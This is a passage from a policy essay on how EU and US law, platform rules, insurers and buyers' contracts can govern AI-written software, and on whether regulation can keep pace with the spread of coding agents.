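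From December 2027, the invoicing company will have to assess its program's security risks, test it regularly, release it without known exploitable flaws and supply free security updates, usually for at least five years. It will also have to document all this and put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the product. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The update duty may be the hardest for vibe coders, because someone will have to repair code years after release that nobody read when it was written.

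The reporting duties already apply. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its program has to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification, including the general nature of the flaw, within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties extend to products that were already on the market (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). Companies don't have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September 2026 (Stanislavova, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

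A program already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from the main duties until its maker changes it in a way that affects its compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. AI-written code added to older products before December 2027 may therefore stay exempt for years, but one big new feature could bring a product under the main duties.

The Act also leaves out a lot of commercial software. The invoicing service probably falls outside it if customers use the service only through a web browser. If the company also sells a phone app that can't work without its servers, the Act covers the app and the server functions it needs. Online services otherwise come under a separate security directive, NIS2, which was proposed in December 2020 and applied 46 months later, in October 2024. Medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment have their own rules. If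 online services account for 65% of new commercial code, as assumed earlier for the shipping delay, the Act could leave out more than half of all new commercial code.

Most manufacturers will also assess their own compliance. Kemper, in *Bad vibes for vibe coding?*, points out that the Act allows AI-written code if the manufacturer meets its duties, and does not explicitly require a person to think through the risk assessment. A company could have an agent write the program, the risk assessment and the technical documentation, and the authorities might notice nothing until an attack did real damage. Kemper therefore expects liability to be the main remedy for insecure vibe-coded products. However, authorities can demand the documents, and every 24-hour warning gives them a reason to do so.

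The Commission proposed the Act two months before ChatGPT came out, so its drafters could hardly have planned for agents that write whole products. The Act still fits such products because it regulates how secure a product is and how its maker handles flaws, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

### Standards, and whether the dates will hold

Some of the Act's requirements, such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity", are vague. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, set out technical ways to meet them. If a company follows such a standard, authorities presume that its product complies with the requirements the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

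The standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are running late. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) describes a European Commission draft from July that would give the standards bodies two more months. Standards for handling vulnerabilities would be due at the end of October 2026 instead of the end of August, and standards for particular kinds of product at the end of December. The Commission attributed the delay to "procedural and technical complexities". At the end of July, it had not cited any standards for the Act.

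In August, the standards body ETSI put 17 draft standards out for approval (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). They cover products such as operating systems, routers and connected toys, and the final versions are expected in December 2026 (SC Media UK, *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward*). But the timeline on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists more standards for 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties apply.

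The invoicing company can assess its own program without any standard, because invoicing software isn't on the Act's list of important products. The list does include browsers, password managers and operating systems, and their makers will need an outside assessor if no cited standard or equivalent covers the product. The Commission wants enough assessors in place by 11 December 2026, but if standards are late, more companies will need assessors at the same time.

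Late standards have delayed EU rules before. The Commission postponed security requirements for wireless devices from August 2024 to 1 August 2025, partly to give manufacturers time to adopt the standards, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices*. The Cyber Resilience Act's dates have not changed so far. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, from July 2026, restates 11 December 2027 for the main duties, and in December 2026 Stanislavova gave the same date. A 12-month postponement, like the one for wireless devices, would raise the total from 63 months to 75.

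### Software bills of materials

The Act also requires a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components. The invoicing program's list might include a library that creates PDF files, with its version number and supplier. When researchers find a flaw in that version, the company can check the list instead of searching its code.

The list has to include at least the libraries that a program uses directly. It can omit the libraries that those depend on, which often contain flaws. Google's researchers found that more than 80% of the Java packages affected by the Log4j flaw did not use the flawed library directly. A minimal list for those packages would have omitted it.

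A bill of materials doesn't record AI authorship because it describes a program component by component. All of the invoicing company's own code belongs to a single component, its product, whether engineers or an agent wrote it. The entry for the PDF library names the supplier but doesn't show whether the supplier used agents. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe AI models built into a product, but a company can ship AI-written code without shipping a model.

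AI can also make the list of a product's components less complete. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) explains that many tools compile this list from files in which programmers declare the packages they use. If an agent copies a vulnerable function from an old library and changes it slightly, the flaw enters the product but the library doesn't appear on the list. Scanning the finished program finds more packages than reading the declarations, but it still misses the altered function.

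Trent also warns that a model may recommend a package that doesn't exist, and that an attacker who notices can publish malicious code under that name. The list may then show the package with no sign that it is dangerous. Trent cites research in which about 20% of recommended packages were invented, but the models it tested are now old. A current agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error message and can correct itself, unless an attacker has already registered the name.

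The Commission can specify the format and elements of the bill of materials, so in principle it could ask for more detail. However, a field for AI authorship would fit badly, because the Act defines the bill of materials as a record of components and their supply chain. A log of commits showing which tool drafted each one and who reviewed it would be a better record of AI authorship, but the Act doesn't require one. Companies also don't have to publish their bills of materials, although authorities can request them.

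### Product liability

The EU has had rules on compensation for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software offered as an online service, so it covers many programs that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A directive takes effect through national laws, which some countries usually pass late.

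Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The company can't avoid liability by arguing that an agent wrote the code or that two engineers reviewed it. It can also be liable for failing to supply security updates after the sale. If it disobeys a court order to disclose evidence, the court can presume that the product was defective.

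Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. Someone who loses family photographs to a faulty update may have a claim. If the refund error costs a shop €10,000 in tax penalties, the shop has no such claim and must rely on its contract, in which the vendor has probably limited its liability. Kemper expects liability to be the main remedy, but this is more convincing for consumer products than for business software. Lawsuits are also slow, so the first judgments on AI-written products may come years after the directive starts to apply.

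### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones such as ranking job applicants, and sets duties for companies that supply general-purpose models. A program does not become an AI system because AI wrote it. The invoicing program calculates tax by fixed rules, so it falls outside the Act even if an agent wrote every line. If the company added a model that rated people's creditworthiness, that part of the product would probably be high-risk, whether an agent or engineers wrote it.

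The EU AI Act applies to the suppliers of the models behind coding agents. Since August 2025, they have had to document new models and give information to companies that build on them. Another provision requires suppliers of AI systems to add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video their systems generate, but it doesn't mention source code. Even if code counts as text, an ordinary edit or compiling the code could remove the mark.

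The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, with the standards unfinished, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Parliament adopted the package, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers its changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly bought itself time. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, industry finds the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

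The amendment took about seven months from proposal to Parliament's vote, whereas the original Act took almost three years. A narrow change can evidently move quickly when a deadline is near, at least if it means less work for companies. The postponement makes no difference to ordinary AI-written software, because the high-risk duties never applied to it.

### Federal attestation in the United States

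Kemper notes that the United States has no general law on the security of software products, only sector-specific rules, liability and contracts. The federal government tried to use its buying power instead. In May 2021, after hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, President Biden ordered agencies to buy software only from vendors that followed secure development practices.

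That order took three years to become a working requirement. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to collect a signed attestation from each vendor, and in 2023 it postponed the deadlines because the form wasn't ready. Agencies had to collect attestations for critical software by June 2024, 37 months after the order, and for other software by September 2024, 40 months after it.

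A vendor's chief executive, or someone acting for them, had to attest on a form that the company built its software in a secure environment, checked it for vulnerabilities and, as far as feasible, tracked where its code came from. The form followed a framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and had no question about AI. NIST's 2024 supplement to the framework made no distinction between human-written and AI-generated source code, on the grounds that developers should check all code before using it.

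In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to start asking for evidence behind the attestations, but President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the attestation requirement itself. Each agency now decides what to ask of its vendors and may still use the form. The requirement had been in force for critical software for about 19 months, roughly half the time it took to introduce. A president can issue such an order without Congress, and a successor can cancel it just as easily.

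Congress was quicker with medical devices. Members introduced a bill on device security in March 2022, and Congress passed a version of it that December as part of a large spending law. Since March 2023, makers of connected devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials and a plan for handling vulnerabilities when they apply for approval. Congress probably moved this quickly largely because the rule was narrow and the agency already reviewed every such application.

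### Rules that apply within days or months

Governments with existing legal powers, and companies that control a platform, can act much faster than a legislature.

| Rule | Time to take effect | Who must comply | Does it depend on knowing that AI wrote the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI models, 2026 | Immediate | The model's supplier | No |
| Google Play's testing rule, 2023 | Days | New individual app developers | No |
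| npm's ban on old publishing keys, 2025 | 11 weeks | People who publish packages | No |
| Gentoo's ban on AI contributions, 2024 | 7 weeks | Contributors to the project | Yes |
| Insurers' AI exclusions, 2026 | Up to a year, at renewal | Insured companies | Yes |
| A buyer's contract terms | Up to about three years, at renewal | That buyer's suppliers | Only if the clause mentions AI |

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The models returned on 1 July. The department could act at once because Congress had passed the underlying law years earlier. Because the order applied to the models, it did not affect code they had already written, and programmers could switch to another company's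 agent the same day. Export controls can interrupt the supply of new AI-written code, but they do not ensure that anyone reviews it.

App stores control which apps reach phones. In November 2023 Google announced that anyone with a personal developer account opened after 13 November would have to test an app with at least 20 people for two weeks before publishing it on Google Play. It later lowered the number to 12. The rule makes it harder to publish hastily generated apps in bulk, and Google can apply it without knowing who or what wrote them. But it covers only new personal accounts on one store, and a company that sells its service through a web browser doesn't need an app store.

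Package registries, the sites from which programmers download libraries, can enforce a rule by changing their own software. In September 2025 a self-spreading malicious program infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. GitHub, which owns npm, announced tighter rules that month and on 9 December cancelled all publishing keys of an older, riskier type. Because the old keys stopped working even for people who had ignored the announcement, the rule left almost no room for non-compliance and, unlike a law, did not depend on inspectors to find offenders.

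Some platform rules take longer. In May 2022, GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code would need two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, by the end of 2023. It probably allowed about 20 months because the change affected so many people, some of whom could have lost access to their accounts.

### Rules that depend on who wrote the code

Some open-source projects have rules about AI. A developer of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, proposed a ban on AI-generated contributions in February 2024, and the project's council adopted it in April. The ban covers only direct contributions to Gentoo. The project can still distribute software that AI agents wrote elsewhere, so its users may run a lot of AI-written code.

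The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, ask contributors to disclose in the commit message which AI tool they used, and the person who submits the change takes full responsibility for it. Both policies rely on honesty, because agents' signatures are easy to remove and detectors are unreliable. A lie defeats the purpose of Gentoo's policy, but the kernel's still works reasonably well because a named person remains responsible and other people review the change.

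In January 2024, the game store Steam began requiring developers to declare content made with AI tools, including code. In January 2026, it narrowed the rule by rewording the form to exclude tools that only make development more efficient. By then, so many programmers used such tools that customers would have learned very little from a declaration that covered code.

Insurers can change their terms without new legislation, though in the United States they often have to file new wording with state regulators. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Most business policies run for a year, so an insurer that adopts such an exclusion can apply it to nearly all its customers within 12 months. General liability policies mostly cover injury and property damage. Software vendors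 usually insure against faulty code with a separate professional liability policy, and at least one insurer, W. R. Berkley, has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for those policies.

If the invoicing company's software fails and its policy excludes AI-written code, the insurer and the company will argue over whether AI wrote the faulty lines. The insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, so missing records could help the company, which would create a perverse incentive not to keep them. Insurers may find it more practical to ask about review and testing before they sell a policy. A policy that excludes all AI-written code would also be hard to sell once most vendors use agents.

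Buyers can set their own terms too. The Cyber Resilience Act explicitly lets public and private buyers demand more security than it requires. A bank could require its suppliers to have an engineer review every change, or to disclose which parts of a product agents wrote. It can put such a clause into new contracts straight away, but existing suppliers don't have to accept it until they renew. If the bank's suppliers are on three-year contracts that expire at an even rate, the clause will be in half the contracts after 18 months and in all of them after three years.

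A review clause is easier to enforce than a disclosure clause, because the bank can ask for the review record of any change without establishing who drafted it. Small customers rarely have the bargaining power to demand either clause. They may still benefit if the vendor uses the same review process for everyone, which is usually simpler than running a separate one for the bank.

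## Comparing the two timetables: how much time is left to act

If a government proposed a broad law on AI-written code this month, and the law took as long as the Cyber Resilience Act (63 months), companies would have to obey it from March 2032. The table compares that date, and the dates of two earlier rules, with the dates for fast, middle and slow adoption. A minus sign means the rule comes too late.

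| Case | Adoption date | New law (March 2032) | Cyber Resilience Act, full duties (December 2027) | Platform rule taking 11 weeks (February 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: agents start 90% of GitHub pull requests | Late October 2027 | −52 months | −6 weeks | +8 months |
| Middle: half of a vendor's code in use is AI-written | December 2031 | −3 months | +48 months | +58 months |
| Slow: 17 years after Copilot's preview | June 2038 | +75 months | +126 months | +136 months |

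The fast case uses the logistic curve for GitHub with a ceiling of 100%. In this case, a new law would take effect more than four years after the 90% mark. The Cyber Resilience Act's full duties would apply about six weeks after that mark, a gap too small to say which would come first. A 12-month postponement like the one for wireless devices would extend the gap to more than a year.

The middle case is the invoicing company, which has agents write 80% of its new code from January 2027. AI-written code comes to make up more than half of its product sometime in 2031. The December date is rounded, so the three-month gap means little. If the company also tripled its output, AI-written code would pass half in 2028, and the law would come more than three years late.

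The slow case adds Redwine and Riddle's 17-year average to June 2021. It deserves the least weight, because programmers have already taken up agents much faster than that average suggests. It might still be roughly right for the last vendors to switch, those with old products and cautious customers. A more realistic range for when half of all vendors will have moved most of their coding to agents is December 2028 to August 2032. A new law would then arrive anywhere from 39 months late to five months early.

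All three dates could be correct, since they describe different things. A threshold of half of all pull requests is no longer much use for planning new rules, because agents reach it by the end of 2026 on GitHub's curves.

### What changes the answer most

The next table starts from the fast case with a new law, where the window is −52 months, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Effect on the window |
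|---|---|
| Agents' share in September was 45%, not 40% | 3 months shorter |
| Commercial software started from 25%, not 40% | 3½ months longer |
| Outside pressure, such as managers' orders, is ten times its historical average | 5 months longer |
| Code takes six months to reach customers | 6 months longer |
| The threshold is 50%, not 90% | 11 months shorter |
| The threshold is half of the code in use | 49 months longer |
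| The ceiling is 80%, not 100% | No deadline, since agents never reach 90% |
| A narrow law takes 12 months | 51 months longer |
| A platform rule takes 11 weeks | 60 months longer |

Errors in the data or the growth rate shift the window by a few months. Counting code in use instead of new pull requests shifts it by about four years, but choosing between the two measures is a decision about what matters, which more data can't settle. The ceiling has the largest effect of any factual assumption, and early data provide very little information about it.

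A better forecast helps a legislature only if knowing how much time is left would change what it does. If a law takes 63 months from proposal to taking effect, a government would have had to propose it by July 2022 in the fast case and by September 2026 in the middle case to have it in force on time. Both dates have passed, so finding out which of these two cases is right would not get the law in force on time. Only in the slow case could a government still wait to propose it, until March 2033.

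Quicker rules add four or five years, but this comparison overstates their advantage because they do much less. When npm cancelled its old publishing keys, it made packages harder to hijack but didn't make anyone review code. The 12-month law on medical devices covered a single industry.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes this passage and recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol.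 Today the harms are plain, but so many other technologies depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

The July 2022 deadline in the fast case, four months before ChatGPT came out, illustrates the dilemma. A legislator drafting a law that summer could hardly have known that agents would copy a repository's existing flaws, or that code review would become the main bottleneck. By 2032 legislators will know far more, but vendors will have years of AI-written code in their products.

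Collingridge had no faith in better prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it at little expense. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that someone who can predict nothing can't tell how much of it to buy. Croy thinks decision-makers can usually predict some of the consequences. That is true of AI-written software, since security researchers knew about SQL injection long before any AI system wrote code vulnerable to it.

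The pacing problem concerns speed rather than knowledge. Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technologies develop ever faster while legislation, regulation and court proceedings are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems fall under outdated rules and others escape meaningful oversight. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) credits the writer Larry Downes with the best summary: technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Unlike most scholars of the subject, Downes was optimistic about this difference.

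Faster lawmaking solves only part of the difficulty. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have had no pacing problem in 1908, but it still wouldn't have known what to require of car makers.

Some rules also go out of date faster than others. In the introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Andrew Askland explains that regulations are often written for a technology as it is at one moment, and their wording fits less well as the technology changes. Steam's disclosure rule for AI-written code was out of date within two years. The Cyber Resilience Act has held up better because it doesn't depend on how programmers write code.

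*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy over two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. One dissenter replied that the lag was "an old argument and not universally true", and that regulation sets out the values to which new technologies must conform. Only two of the 22 people in that round worked in industry.

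Governments have controlled technological risks better than either theory would suggest. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road before making manufacturers cut emissions, but they caught up because scientists already understood most of the pollutants. Regulation also worked well in nuclear power and aviation, partly because a small number of competent organisations run them. Control took longer when scientists first had to discover how a product caused harm, as with the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer.

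Parson lists AI among the technologies that are hard to control because they are diffuse and badly defined. AI-written code is a narrower category, and most of its known flaws are familiar types, so it may be closer to the dirty cars. But Parson counts late control as a success only where the delay did not lead to sudden or irreversible damage. Flawed software can cause irreversible damage, because repairing the program does not take back customer records that attackers have already copied.

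### Acting before habits harden

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for early action because early choices about a technology shape what is possible later, and "policy windows do not remain open indefinitely". Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report, which is about the most capable AI models and doesn't endorse any particular law.

Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as their main precedent. Its first protocols served a small community of users who trusted one another. Researchers were already calling for better computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and compromised 5–10% of connected computers within a day. A court convicted Morris under a 1986 law, but the weaknesses remained as the internet became a commercial network.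 Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the chance to secure the internet's foundations had passed.

This comparison is more convincing for some rules than for others. Changing an internet protocol requires thousands of organisations to switch together, so a bad early choice can last for decades. The invoicing company, however, can decide by itself to review agents' code more carefully, and could do so in 2032 almost as easily as in 2027. If a rule on review comes late, several years of protection are lost, but the rule can still work from then on. Delay is worse for a rule on record-keeping, because the company can't recover the history of changes that nobody logged.

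Early rules can also become outdated. If a government had legislated in 2022 with code-completion tools in mind, it might have required programmers to log every suggestion they accepted, and the log would omit nearly everything that agents now write. To address this problem, Bommasani and colleagues want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures, as well as its number, when the technology changes.

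### Rules that ignore who wrote the code

A law that treats AI-written and human-written code alike does not have to take effect before AI adoption reaches a particular level. A duty on every vendor to repair known flaws, for example, applies equally whether agents write 40% or 90% of the code when it takes effect. The European Commission's guidance on lawmaking favours this approach, known as technology neutrality, and the Cyber Resilience Act follows it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) approaches the question differently, disputing the constant calls to "future proof" the law against AI and other new technologies.

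For most security rules this seems the best answer to the timing problem, but adoption still matters because it affects how much there is to inspect. Suppose an authority can examine 500 products a year out of 10,000 on the market. If agents help companies bring the total to 25,000, a product's yearly chance of inspection falls from 5% to 2% under the same law.

The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues had similar priorities. Asked what would keep the EU's AI Act up to date, 84% rated enforcement resources as important, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI. Only 18 people answered, so the difference is about four people. Still, enforcement resources matter a great deal for a law like the Cyber Resilience Act, which relies mostly on self-assessment.

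A neutral law can also require most of the records that a regulator would want. It could make vendors log who reviewed each change, whether a person or an AI drafted it, which would avoid arguments about how much AI help makes code AI-written. But it protects only the customers of the products it covers. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves out most online services, and a government that wanted to extend it to them would have to start a new rule-making process, which would take more time.

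### Rules that start when adoption reaches a threshold

A government can also pass a rule in advance that takes effect when adoption reaches a set level. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes this for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, but the method also applies to software.

Liu divides the delay in governing a technology into three measurable parts. Observational lag is the time before anyone can reliably see how widely companies use the technology. Institutional lag is the time from a confirmed signal to a real response, such as an enforceable duty or a formal review. Public statements and early consultations don't count as a response. Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out. In one example, a review of warehouse robots would begin if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20%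 in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also begin if one platform controlled more than half of a region's automated capacity. Liu describes these thresholds as illustrative, not tested.

A similar rule for software might require a person to review every change once AI drafts half of all pull requests. If it takes three months to confirm the figure and vendors get another 12 to prepare, the duty would apply 15 months after the threshold is reached. That delay would be the same whether AI took one year or ten to reach the threshold, so nobody would need to forecast the date.

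Fifteen months is still slow compared with GitHub's curve, on which agents go from 50% to 90% in about 11 months. A duty triggered at 50% would take effect four months after the 90% mark. To have it in force by the 90% mark, the government would have needed to set the trigger at about 32%, a level the curve passed in July 2026. The law containing the trigger would also have to be in place first, and a broad law could take another 63 months. Triggers are therefore more useful for slower changes, such as the build-up of AI-written code in use, or where an agency already has the power to set them.

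Triggers also need a number that people trust, and nobody publishes one for commercial software, so what Liu calls the observational lag has not ended. A trigger tied to signed public commits could fail if Anthropic changed Claude Code's default setting, and one based on Amplifying's erratic samples of pull requests might have switched off in the autumn of 2026. Liu expects companies to game the indicators and recommends using data that outsiders can audit and revising the thresholds regularly.

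### Letting organisations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit the effects of AI more than its abilities do. They consider AI a transformative technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared it to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Slowing its spread "can buy valuable time", they write, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They want governments and companies to reform their institutions and invest in resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Bommasani was also a lead writer of the California report, so one can evidently expect organisations to change slowly and still want governments to act early.

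Evidence from software companies partly supports them. Chen and Stratton found that slow code review kept much of agents' extra output from becoming finished work. Such a bottleneck gives governments more time than the GitHub curve implies.

However, companies can remove this bottleneck in an afternoon by dropping the check that causes it, as some teams already seem to be doing. Kapoor and colleagues also see AI improving rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to verify, with a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. Much of programming is easy to verify, so AI may spread through software faster than through most other work.

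Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, raises the objection that organisations that reform rapidly may break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely answers that doing nothing isn't neutral either, because the tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits.

Resilience is the ability to limit the damage from a failure and recover from it. A shop that relies on the invoicing service is more resilient if it can export its invoices, restore yesterday's copy and switch to another vendor within a week. These precautions help in the fast, middle and slow cases, and against both human and AI mistakes. But they leave customers to pay for damage that the vendor might have prevented more cheaply, and they can't undo a leak of private data.

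### The cost of acting too early or too late

Bommasani and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report on the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. The EU's AI Act illustrates the risk of acting on limited evidence. Companies that prepared in time for its high-risk duties, due in August 2026, did so without finished standards, and lawmakers then postponed the duties.

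Which mistake is worse depends on the rule. In the earlier example, the invoicing company would have to record the origin of 150 new units of code over five years. Those records would later save it from rechecking 94 of its 200 units. Keeping records from the start is therefore worth the money if

150 × r < 94 × c × q

where r is the cost of recording one unit, c is the cost of rechecking one, and q is the probability that a regulator or a serious incident will ever force the company to recheck its code. If q is only 10%, records still pay for themselves as long as recording a unit costs less than about 6% of rechecking it. Since software can produce most of the log automatically, that seems likely.

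Reviewing a change when it is made may cost about as much as rechecking it later, so the cost would weigh against mandatory human review unless early review also prevented harm. It may well, but nobody has measured how much harm it prevents per hour of an engineer's time. Requiring every vendor to review every line could also lock in a practice that better automated checks might soon replace.

The record-keeping rule is close to what Collingridge recommended. If it proves useless, the government can repeal it and vendors will have lost little. Croy's objection still applies, because someone has to estimate q, but a rough guess is enough when the rule costs vendors so little.

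Parson also wants early rules to include powers to tighten or loosen them as knowledge improves. Parson would give more of the decisions to technical bodies, while acknowledging that this would take some authority away from elected ones. Rules that are easy to loosen are also easy to abandon, as happened with the short-lived US attestation requirement.

### What governments can still control after agents spread

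Even if nearly every vendor used agents, only a few companies would supply most of them. Menlo Ventures estimates that Claude Code and Codex already account for about 71% of what companies spend on AI coding tools. Liu describes a similar pattern in robotics, where control is concentrated among the suppliers of models and platforms while the harm occurs at the sites that use them. Liu argues that responsibility should rest with those who have control.

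A regulator could ask these suppliers to have their agents, by default, log each change, run a security scan before proposing it, and warn about insecure code nearby. The suppliers could deliver these changes in an ordinary update, and most vendors would have them within weeks. The US export-control order against Anthropic showed how quickly a government can reach a supplier, but it stopped a service, and improving one takes more cooperation. However, customers can switch off these defaults unless a law or contract forbids it, and a mistake in one widely used security scan would affect thousands of products at once.

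This form of control may not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses "governance window" in a different sense, for the period in which a few large companies are far ahead and rules can target them. It compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with someone who always spends $1,000. Because hardware and algorithms improve, the fixed budget buys about 3.9 times as much effective computing each year as the year before, and the leader's growing budget buys about 14 times as much. But each further increase in computing improves a model less than the one before, so in the paper's main calculation the gap between the two models starts to shrink after a little over three years. With an older estimate of how computing improves models, the gap starts to shrink after about ten years.

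The model measures how well AI predicts text, which is only a rough guide to how well an agent handles a large codebase. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the model holds for newer training methods that go beyond imitating human writing. Suppliers may also keep their customers after rivals catch up, because companies have connected the agents to their repositories and trained staff to use them. But a vendor that disliked a supplier's mandatory checks would have more alternatives each year, including models it could run on its own machines.

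Control over how software reaches customers should last longer. A developer who switches to a cheap, unregulated model still needs npm to publish a JavaScript library widely, and Apple's or Google's store to reach most phones. Large buyers and insurers can also keep asking for review records, whichever model wrote the code. These controls have little effect on a small company that sells through its own website, writes its own code and has no large customers. For such companies, governments would have to rely on product law and liability, which work just as well after agents have spread, if someone enforces them.
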